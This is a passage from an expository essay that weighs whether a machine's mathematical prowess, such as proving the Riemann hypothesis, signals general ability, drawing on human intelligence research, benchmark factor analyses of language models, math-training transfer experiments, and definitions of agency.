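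$$\lambda_{\text{maths}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.41\times 0.55}{0.38}}\approx 0.77$$

The same method gives loadings of 0.71 for reading and 0.53 for nonverbal reasoning. Multiplying the mathematics and reading loadings, 0.77 and 0.71, gives the 0.55 in the table. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test that *g* accounts for, so *g* accounts for 59% of the variation in mathematics, 51% in reading and 28% in nonverbal reasoning, or 46% on average. The rest is specific to each test or is measurement error.

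Almost any three positive correlations yield three loadings, so this solution is no evidence that a single factor exists. Four tests would give six correlations and only four loadings, so a single factor could fail to fit. The loadings also depend on which tests are included. Two of these three are school subjects, so this version of *g* is weighted towards schooling. Nonverbal reasoning has the lowest loading here, although fluid intelligence has one of the highest in larger sets of tests.

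A single factor can fit the scores on dozens of tests without being a single ability in the mind. Peng and colleagues describe a rival account called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. Over some years, this would make the scores correlate even without a general ability. Shared genes could have a similar effect. Trzaskowski and colleagues (2013) found signs that the same genes influence many different abilities, though they wanted larger samples because their results for seven-year-olds were less clear.

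### Two estimates, and why they differ

The best-known evidence about mathematics comes from England. Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 pupils who took a reasoning test at age 11 and national exams, called GCSEs, at 16. They extracted *g* from the reasoning test and compared it with results in 25 subjects. It accounted for 58.6% of the variation in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. The square root of 0.586 is about 0.77, so *g* at 11 correlated at about 0.77 with mathematics five years later. (The match with the loading above is a coincidence, because the two calculations used different tests.)

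This is a strong relation by the standards of psychology. Of the pupils with average *g*, 58% went on to get at least five good GCSEs, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.41 is much weaker, with fluid intelligence accounting for only 17% of the variation in mathematical skill. They offer a good explanation for the difference, which is that tests like the one Deary and colleagues used include reasoning with words and numbers, so they partly measure what schools teach.

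The *CAT4 international technical report*, from that test's publisher, GL Education, compares the current edition with England's national tests for 11-year-olds. Mathematics scores correlated at 0.74 with the whole reasoning test, 0.71 with its number section, 0.63 with its verbal section and 0.62 with its nonverbal section. By this estimate, leaving out words and numbers lowers the correlation by 0.12, about a third of the gap between 0.77 and 0.41.

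Measurement error probably explains a good part of the rest. Deary and colleagues estimated *g* from several tests together, which removes much of the chance variation in any single score, whereas many of the correlations in the meta-analysis involve a single short test. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two scores, a true correlation of 0.51 will appear as 0.41. Peng and colleagues also included young children and simple skills, and the relation is weaker for both. For example, fluid intelligence correlated at 0.35 with calculation but 0.43 with word problems.

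Both estimates are right, but they measure different things. The publisher's 0.62 or 0.63 is a fairer guide to whether a good mathematician is good at *other* things. The 0.77 comes from a test with a number section, so both sides of that comparison include some mathematics.

### What a high score predicts about one person

Take someone 3 standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level that about one person in 740 reaches if scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of *r*, the best estimate of that person's general ability is 3*r* standard deviations above average, and people with the same score vary around the estimate with a standard deviation of:

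$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.77, the estimate is 2.31 and the remaining spread is 0.64. On the IQ scale, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, that means an IQ of about 135, with 95% of such people between 116 and 153. Lower correlations change the picture a good deal:

| Correlation | Expected general ability | Remaining spread | Chance of being below average | Chance of also being 3 or more above |
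|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 2.31 | 0.64 | 1 in 7,000 | 14% |
| 0.62 | 1.86 | 0.78 | 1 in 110 | 7% |
| 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 1 in 11 | 3% |

So the teacher's brilliant pupil is very likely above average in general ability, at least on the two higher correlations. But on any of the correlations, the pupil is probably less exceptional in general ability than in mathematics, because exceptional mathematicians usually owe some of their position to things that don't help elsewhere, such as a specific skill with quantities. Calvin and colleagues (2010) found that better quantitative skills explained half of boys' lead over girls in school mathematics.

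These numbers depend on the bell curve and the straight-line relation holding at the extremes, which school exam results can't confirm. Far more than one pupil in 740 got the top GCSE grade, so the grade could not distinguish a very good pupil from a future Fields medallist. The prediction also applies only when nothing else is known about the person. If the teacher learns that the new pupil speaks no English, the teacher should stop expecting good essays in English, even though the mathematics score is still excellent.

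### Calculating savants

A few people, whom psychologists call savants, calculate superbly but struggle with most other things. *Brain development of a school-aged boy with autism spectrum condition* describes an autistic boy of nearly nine with an intellectual disability. When he was seven or eight, his language was like that of a child between three and a half and five. Yet he could multiply three- and four-digit numbers in 20 seconds.

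The most famous savants are the autistic twins whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in a 1985 book. They swapped large prime numbers as a game. *Are prime numbers special?* notes that some of their numbers went beyond Sacks's table of primes, so he couldn't check them. The same review describes a better-controlled case from 1990. Michael, a young autistic man, was right 70% of the time in a task with prime numbers above 10,000, while a mathematically trained comparison subject was slower and right only 40% of the time.

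Some savants can name the weekday for any date, and according to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* they can also work backwards, for example by listing the years in which March begins on a Friday. They have mastered the rules of the calendar rather than just memorising answers, though they usually can't state those rules as a procedure. This is real skill with a system of symbols, but it can be very narrow. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* points out that some people who can recognise or produce large primes can't do mental arithmetic.

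The boy doesn't fit the formula above. Suppose his calculation skill is 3 standard deviations above average and his general ability is 2 below, roughly the threshold for intellectual disability. At a correlation of 0.77, fewer than one in 100 billion people with his mathematical score should have general ability that low. A few savants would barely change a correlation based on 70,000 pupils. But their existence suggests that the relation doesn't hold when development is unusual enough, and a language model's development is far more unusual than any savant's.

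However, we can learn only so much about the mathematical machine from savants. Fast calculation is a small part of mathematics, and none of these savants proved a new theorem. Research mathematics may need a wider range of abilities than finding primes does, at least in people.

### Separate networks in the brain

If mathematics and language used the same parts of the brain, we might expect skill at one to bring skill at the other. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) tested whether the two share brain areas by scanning 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of equal standing. Participants heard statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. Others were about history and nature, such as the claim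 that citizens in ancient Greece who couldn't pay their debts became slaves.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, a network at the sides and front of the brain became active. It barely overlapped with the areas that handle sentences and general knowledge, but overlapped with the areas that both groups used for simple sums and recognising numerals. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because easy mathematical statements activated the network more than hard statements about other subjects.

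A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. Brain damage is better evidence of which areas are needed, and Amalric and Dehaene cite patients who lost most of their language but could still understand numbers and even do algebra. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) found much the same network in blind mathematicians as in sighted ones, so the network doesn't depend on sight.

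The mathematicians got 65% of the non-mathematical questions right and the other academics got 64%, so expertise in mathematics came with no advantage in general knowledge. This is a weak test of whether mathematicians are brighter than other people, because Amalric and Dehaene deliberately chose a comparison group with similar academic careers.

The scans count against the idea that mathematical skill is a form of language skill, but they do not separate mathematics from reasoning in general. The mathematical network overlaps with what neuroscientists call the multiple demand system, a set of areas that become active in many kinds of difficult task, so mathematicians may be using a general capacity for solving problems.

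Arithmetic and reading correlate at 0.55, but they could still depend on different parts of the brain. Separate abilities can rise and fall together from person to person because the same genes, homes and schools shape them all. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs because the same genes and childhood diet affect both.

### Whether training one skill improves others

The correlation could also arise because learning mathematics makes people better at other things. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training improves a closely related skill, from far transfer, in which it improves a distant one. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near transfer) or at Chinese (far transfer).

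Chess is a useful test case because it is abstract and difficult. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on cognitive tests. Children who received chess lessons gained 0.34 standard deviations more on tests of thinking and school subjects than children who didn't. The corresponding gains were 0.16 for music lessons and 0.12 for training in working memory (holding information in mind while using it).

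Most of this apparent benefit disappears in better experiments. A child who starts something new and exciting, and knows that adults expect improvement, may try harder on the next test whatever the activity was. To rule this out, researchers give the comparison group another new activity. With such comparison groups, the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.03 for music and from 0.18 to 0.05 for working memory training. Only one chess study had such a group, and the gain there was 0.10. Near transfer remained much stronger, as people trained on one memory task improved by 0.44 on other memory tasks.

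Gobet and Sala later pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, adding video games and games that involve exercise. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections and 0.00 when they kept only the studies with active comparison groups and allowed for journals' preference for positive results. In 2019, forty-eight researchers in the field argued that different kinds of training should have different effects. Gobet and Sala reply that the differences between kinds are no larger than chance would produce.

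So chess players are probably brighter on average because bright people take up chess and do well at it. The same could be true of mathematicians, although these studies didn't train anyone in mathematics. However, Peng and colleagues found that children's mathematics predicted their later fluid intelligence, even after allowing for their earlier scores, and they cite studies in which reasoning scores drop over the summer holidays. Years of schooling may well improve reasoning in a way that a few months of chess can't. But schools teach reading, science and much else alongside mathematics, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to mathematics.

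A pupil's high score in mathematics is informative mainly because it helps to identify a pupil who was already able, and much less because learning mathematics made the pupil better at other things. Engineers trained the machine, and aimed some of that training at mathematics in particular, so its high score may not indicate general ability in the same way.

### Why the correlation doesn't carry over

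Everyone in these studies had a human brain and a human childhood, and nearly all of them went to school. Even the brain network that responds to mathematics seems to be shared. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, scanned children from the end of preschool to second grade and found the network already in place at the start. Parts of it responded more strongly to mathematics over the next two years, but the children's age and schooling increased together so closely that it was hard to tell which caused the change.

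Schools then teach mathematics and reading to the same children for about a decade, and a child who is often ill or has a bad teacher may fall behind in both. The correlation of 0.77 reflects the combined effect of these shared influences on English teenagers at one time, so mathematical skill and general ability need not go together in other cases.

The correlation of 0.77 between mathematical skill and general ability was found in people, so it can't be used to estimate the general ability of a pocket calculator. Suppose a calculator is 10 standard deviations better than the average person at arithmetic, which is probably an understatement. Applying the correlation would give the absurd result that its general ability is 7.7 standard deviations above average, higher than that of any person who has ever lived.

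Unlike a calculator, the machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis learned from text on almost every subject, and it may be very capable outside mathematics. But the correlation between mathematical skill and general ability in people is not evidence that it is. To use its proofs as a sign of general ability, a judge needs to know how skills correlate across AI models and whether training a model in mathematics improves its other work.

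## Mathematical skill as a sign of general ability in machines

Someone who says that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis must be good at most other things could be making any of these claims:

- Nothing can be superb at mathematics without having general ability.
- AI models with higher mathematics scores tend to score higher on other tests.
- Training a model in mathematics makes it better at other things.

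Specialised provers show that a machine can solve competition mathematics problems without general ability. In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, nearly as many as an average gold medallist. It paired a small language model, trained only on machine-generated geometry theorems, with a program that used fixed rules to deduce everything it could from a diagram. When the program could not reach a proof, the language model added a point or line to the diagram and the program ran again. The system could not be used for everyday arithmetic, such as adding up a bill, and people had to translate each problem from English into a form it could process.

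A defender could answer that olympiad geometry is a small, closed subject, and that research mathematics draws on so much that only a general system could do it. This conjecture may be true, since no narrow system is known to have settled a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. But people once believed much the same about chess, and narrow programs now play it better than any human.

### Scores across models

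The psychologists' method also works on AI models, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks (standard tests) in place of exams. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, ranging from school mathematics to health, ethics and history. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people. The test with the highest loading on this factor, 0.96, covered algebra, statistics and econometrics.

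The choice of tests weakens this apparent evidence that mathematics is a better sign of general ability in language models than in people. Five of the 12 tests were mathematical, so the general factor partly reflected mathematical skill, and none of the tests covered vision, short-term memory or speed. The mathematical tests also differed in what they measured. Two tests built from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35, while the algebra and statistics questions correlated at 0.86 with questions about health. Short tests are noisy, which explains some of the low figure but probably not all of it.

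Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. An intelligence test needs problems that are new to the test-taker, and it is hard to know which problems were in a model's training data.

Studies of newer models find the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that one dimension accounted for 79% of the variation on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. That sample had 96 entries, but the same model can appear several times at different settings.

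The share of variation in test scores that a single general factor explains depends heavily on which models and tests are included. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across 19 models and five tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, from a more varied set of tests that includes video and computer use.

### Why the scores rise together

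A model from 2025 is usually better than one from 2023 at nearly everything, because its makers had more computing power, more data and better methods. If a sample includes models from both years, two skills will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

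Krakauer's figures give an idea of the size of this effect. Release date accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and for 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If *x* and *y* are the two scores and *t* is the release date, the correlation between the scores has a part that the date explains and a part that it doesn't:

$$r_{xy}=r_{xt}\,r_{yt}+r_{xy\cdot t}\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}$$

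$$\approx 0.69\times 0.85+0.47\times\sqrt{0.53\times 0.28}\approx 0.58+0.18=0.76$$

The 0.47 in the second line is the correlation that remained after Krakauer removed the trend over time. So the date alone would make the two scores correlate at about 0.58, and everything else they share adds about 0.18.

School arithmetic and the science test had the weakest remaining correlation. Scores on MATH, a test of harder competition problems, still correlated with the science test at 0.86 after the same adjustment. Hard mathematics may be a much better sign of scientific reasoning than school arithmetic is, although with 19 models either correlation could be some way off. Across all five tests, removing the trend lowered the main dimension's share from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment in Zhu's larger sample lowered the leading factor's share by about 15 percentage points.

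Krakauer also subtracts the general dimension from the scores, finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, and interprets this as underlying specialisation. But the subtraction alone would produce most of these negative correlations. When five tests contribute about equally to a dimension, what remains of their scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They linked competition mathematics with graduate science, and school word problems with writing short programs.

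Adjusting for release date does not adjust for size, because developers release large and small models in the same month. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that factor analysis borrowed from psychology often measures model size. Ordinary factor analysis of a public leaderboard produced one dominant factor that closely followed size. Kearns then fitted a model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size.

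A hospital that is choosing between two ordinary commercial models and knows only their mathematics scores should prefer the higher scorer, because whatever made that model good at mathematics, whether size, a later release date or a richer developer, probably helped it elsewhere. But if a developer has spent a year improving one model's mathematics in particular, the correlation is a poor guide to how that work affected the model's other skills, because most of the models in these samples did not get their higher scores that way.

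### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. A high mathematics score would accompany other high scores in both worlds, but in the contingent world it would mainly indicate that the developer had money and broad ambitions.

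Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is a second, much smaller dimension in the scores. Models at one end did well at office tasks, operating a computer and building a factory in a video game, but relatively badly at tasks involving video and at the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models closest to that end were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

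This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI accepts, because the second dimension was only on the border of statistical significance. It also describes the models of 2025. About a year later Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof, so Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed it by working on mathematics or by raising some more general ability, and only the second would fit the deep world.

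Zhu tested the question differently, by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. Several dimensions predicted the hidden scores slightly better than a single index did, but the single index did better under another family of prediction methods. A single general dimension is therefore a good summary of what benchmarks measure, though perhaps not a complete one. Finding out why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together requires changing a model's mathematical skill and seeing which other abilities change.

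### Training a model on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by surveying more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Many had improved at mathematics without improving elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

The researchers therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In imitation training, a larger model wrote worked solutions, the researchers kept those with correct answers, and training made the copy more likely to produce the same words. In reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

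The reinforcement method compares several of the model's own attempts at the same problem, so the model learns only from things it could already write. If it makes eight attempts and two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but it changes nothing if all eight are right.

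These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
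| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

To summarise them, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on the last four tests, which need little reasoning, by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement copy, the gain on AIME 2024 is (55.7 − 13.0) ÷ 13.0, or 3.28, and the rest follow in the same way:

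$$\text{transfer index}=\frac{(1.82+0.09+0.01+0.14)/4}{(3.28+3.09+0.45+0.21)/4}\approx\frac{0.52}{1.76}\approx 29\%$$

The imitation copy's index is −41%, compared with 29% for the reinforcement copy. Most of that 29% comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the reinforcement copy's index falls to about 5%, while the imitation copy's changes only slightly, to −37%. The evidence that imitation did damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement helped.

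The index is also weak because it divides by the gain in mathematics. A third copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, had a smaller average loss on the four tests than the copy in the table (45% against 65%). Its index was worse, at −250%, only because its gain in mathematics was so small.

Some of these changes may reflect the form of the answers more than the models' ability. Testers usually run HaluEval with yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score about 50%, so the imitation copy's score of 2.3% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the imitation copy filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were working on a competition problem. The reinforcement copy wrote much as the original model would have. The imitation copy failed at the task, but this doesn't show that it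 had lost its knowledge of how emails work.

The evidence that reinforcement learning helps is more convincing on tests that do require reasoning. After training on mathematics alone, the reinforcement copy rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming. The imitation copy gained nearly as much in science but fell to 21.9% in programming.

### How far the benefit reaches

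Developers who treat proof as a route to general reasoning can cite evidence that mathematical training helps models with other tasks. A program can check the answers to a huge number of mathematical problems, so a model can practise without a person marking its work. The skills it practises, such as splitting a problem into cases, checking a step or abandoning a failed approach, are useful in many other subjects. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) concludes that reasoning patterns from mathematical training transfer to broader logical and programming tasks.

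The results are more modest than that conclusion suggests, since the small models in the study kept their scores outside mathematics or improved slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics. Preserving skills is useful to a developer, but it falls far short of showing that mathematics makes a model generally capable.

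Training in other subjects also seems to improve mathematics more than training in mathematics improves other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement on four subjects separately. Training on any of them improved its mathematics, but its performance on logic and puzzles improved little without practice on logic and puzzles themselves. If practice at puzzles raises a mathematics score, some of the rise probably comes from general habits, such as working step by step and stating the answer clearly. It would be a mistake to treat mathematics as the cause of those habits.

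In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found that transfer between mathematics problems depends more on a shared method than on a shared topic. They grouped problems in probability and combinatorics by whether the solution used an invariant or double counting. An invariant is something that stays fixed through every change. For example, dominoes can't cover a chessboard that lacks two opposite corners, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Double counting means counting the same things in two ways, such as counting the handshakes at a party by person and then by pair.

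The researchers trained models on one group of worked solutions and tested them on another. Before a test on probability problems that use an invariant, for example, a model studied either combinatorics problems solved with an invariant or probability problems solved with the other method. Each group served as the same-method material in some comparisons and the same-topic material in others, so one group being better training material could not alone explain the average result. Models that studied the same method did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also did better in all 20 when the researchers repeated the experiment with number theory, geometry and two other methods, this time by an average of 14.3 points. Problems that shared a topic were worded more alike than problems that shared a method. For one of the five models, studying the same topic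 with the other method lowered its average score.

This was imitation training on machine-written problems, with models of four to eight billion parameters, and the tests covered only mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found that models improved on other mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning but not after imitation, so the training method matters within mathematics too. Still, the result of Goudarzi and colleagues suggests that mathematical training probably helps most with tasks that can use the same methods, such as programming and much of physics, and least with tasks that can't, such as calming an angry customer.

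All the experiments used small models with one narrow course of training. The companies behind the theorems of 2026 train far larger models on many subjects, and they have not published a comparison of models trained with and without mathematics. For the machine in this case, the causal claim therefore has some support for tasks close to mathematics and very little for other tasks.

### Uneven profiles

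GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath but failed most of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, the test of everyday vision. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but human performance provides a common reference. Very few people could solve even one problem in that tier, whereas ordinary people find the counting questions easy. The model's abilities are very uneven, even allowing for how researchers selected the counting questions.

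It may seem odd that profiles can be this uneven when scores correlate so strongly. An invented example shows that there is no conflict:

| | Hard proofs | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 70% | 15% |
| Model C | 98% | 27% |
| Ordinary person | 0% | 99% |

Among the three models, scores on the proofs and on counting correlate at more than 0.99. Yet every model is far better than people at one task and far worse at the other. A correlation across models only describes how they compare with each other, so it doesn't show that the best of them can do what a person can.

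Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect such profiles to be normal for AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A system has "strange intelligence" to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, or its inner workings, are unlike ours. An AI's origins are nothing like a human's, so there is little reason for its abilities to become human-like on the way to surpassing ours in many areas.

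They also argue that no single number can measure general intelligence. To produce one, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. A different list with different weights would be just as reasonable and could give a very different answer. They therefore conclude that neither success on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, nor a bizarre failure settles whether a machine has broad ability.

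Whether a machine or a person ranks higher in general ability depends on how much weight each task gets, because each is better at different tasks. The weights matter less when one model beats another at nearly everything, since almost any choice of weights then gives the same ranking. Benchmarks suggest this is common among language models, so it can make sense to call one model more generally capable than another even if neither has a definite place on a scale with humans.

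Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a number of this sort in 2025. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they assess it in ten domains taken from a leading theory of human abilities. Mathematics is one, alongside others such as memory, vision and hearing. Each domain counts for 10%, so a system that could do only mathematics would score at most 10%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly object that equal weights are arbitrary and that a theory of human abilities may be a poor way to divide up a machine's. For the present question, the ten separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that a system can score perfectly in mathematics and still lack other abilities.

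Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, draws a harsher conclusion from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them while people notice no difference. He takes them as evidence that what the network has learned is superficial and that people credit it with concepts it lacks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that later experiments found networks responding consistently to real features of the data that people can't see, and that nobody questions human intelligence because of optical illusions.

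They are right about isolated mistakes. Marcus's argument is stronger when failures are common and follow a pattern, as when a model gets most counting questions wrong. Such a pattern may not show that the model is unintelligent, but someone judging the model can use it to decide which tasks not to give the model.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, would judge a system's general ability mainly by whether it originates new concepts, and much less by whether it proves theorems. He has good reason to separate the two, because a person who states a conjecture has already supplied the concepts and decided that the question is worth asking. A prover can therefore succeed by searching very well within a framework that others made. Someone who invents a concept, as mathematicians once invented the group or the limit, has to notice something that no existing question is about.

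The results of 2026 are hard to assess by this standard, because nobody yet understands the longest proofs well enough to say whether they contain ideas that mathematicians will want to name and reuse. Such ideas would be better evidence that the system can cope with the unfamiliar, which is part of general cognition. They would still not be evidence of breadth, because a machine could invent deep concepts in number theory and be unable to count physical objects such as eggs.

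### What happened with chess

Chess was once the standard example of a task that required intelligence. The belief had some basis in people, since chess players tend to be brighter than average. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing except play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that not even the cleverest chess program could find its way to city hall. Nearly twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo showed again that a machine could excel at a game without general ability, this time at go, where Deep Blue's methods had not worked well.

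Opinion about chess changed once machines mastered it, and AI researchers have often complained that people stop counting an achievement as intelligence as soon as a machine manages it. The complaint is fair when someone changes the standard only to avoid admitting that a machine has met it. But people also learned from Deep Blue that a machine could master chess without being able to think about much else, which they had believed impossible.

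Probability makes the lesson more precise. The effect of a score on the odds that a system is broadly capable is:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{broad})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{narrow})}$$

Suppose that people in 1960 thought one in ten broadly capable machines would play chess like a grandmaster, but only one in a thousand narrow ones. Seeing a machine play that well would then have multiplied the odds that it was broadly capable by 100. Once programmers knew how to build chess engines, perhaps half of all narrow game-playing programs could reach that level, and seeing one do so would divide the odds by five. The evidence changed because a larger share of narrow machines could play well, even though chess was still as hard for people.

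So far, mathematics has gone differently from chess. The systems behind the best-known results of 2026 came from companies that build general language models, and Claude can discuss both recipes and zeta functions. Deep Blue had no such range, so dismissing these systems as "just like chess" ignores what else they can do. But their ability to discuss recipes already shows that range, and their proofs add little further evidence of it. For example, no one could tell from a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad whether it came from a general language model or from a system that wrote its proofs in Lean.

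### When a mathematics score is informative

A mathematics score is most useful for predicting a system's other abilities when the system resembles those in which the correlation was found. In today's evidence, these are language models trained broadly on text, whose developers did not single out mathematics for special effort. The system should be compared with models of similar size and date, or much of its predicted advantage will just be the usual difference between newer and older models. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still score low on Epoch AI's general index.

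The test also has to be hard enough to separate the best models. When they all score above 95%, the remaining gaps are mostly noise and predict little. The problems should also be new. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on intelligence write a new set of tests for such machines, which engineers could not prepare them for. Open problems meet this condition better than any benchmark, although related unpublished work may have reached the training data.

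The judge should also check that the score came from the system people will use, not from thousands of copies working together. The score should count for less the more a new task differs from mathematics in its methods and in how easily anyone can check the result.

If the owners kept a copy of the machine from before its mathematical training, the judge can do much better than reason from correlations. Suppose that the judge writes a fresh set of tasks and gives both copies the same tools and time. The figures are invented:

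| Task | Before mathematical training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 12% | 90% |
| Finding faults in a program | 41% | 63% |
| Planning a hospital's weekly rota | 38% | 52% |
| Answering a customer's complaint | 74% | 75% |
| Following a page of house rules | 81% | 66% |

The machine's skill at answering complaints doesn't show that mathematical brilliance brings general ability, because the earlier copy answered them just as well when it could barely do mathematics. That skill presumably came from its broad training on text. The mathematical training does seem to have helped with programs and rotas, which have many steps and definite constraints. But it made the machine worse at following house rules, and the judge should read those answers to see whether it misunderstood the rules or only buried its replies in unnecessary reasoning.

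The owners may have no earlier copy, or may refuse to share it. The judge then has to test the machine directly on the work they want it to do. The judge should begin with the tasks least like mathematics, because the machine's theorems provide the least information about those.

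## Whether reasoning skill makes a system an agent

A machine could do well at every task the judge sets and still do nothing until someone gave it the next one. Ability is different from agency, and how much they differ depends on what "agent" means. Four definitions cover most of the disagreement, and each has a test.

### Four definitions and their tests

The loosest definition of an agent, from Dennett's intentional stance, is anything whose behaviour people can usefully understand as an attempt to achieve some objective. One can test a system by predicting what it will do in varied situations, once from its supposed goal and once from its mechanism, and checking whether the goal helps the prediction. But a thing can look purposeful by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Dennett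 could answer, as he did about the thermostat, that giving the rock a goal doesn't help predict what it will do, though a more elaborate accident would be harder to dismiss.

Kenton and colleagues rule out accidents by asking what would happen if the world worked differently. Their agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If someone widens the pipe, the rock stays as it is. A mouse does better. Put it in the middle of three squares, on ice, with cheese in the right square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left. The mouse goes where it aims 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time, so if it aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

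$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

Aiming left gives 0.30, so the mouse aims right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will aim left. It will also aim left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time.

The same method reveals the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which means that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

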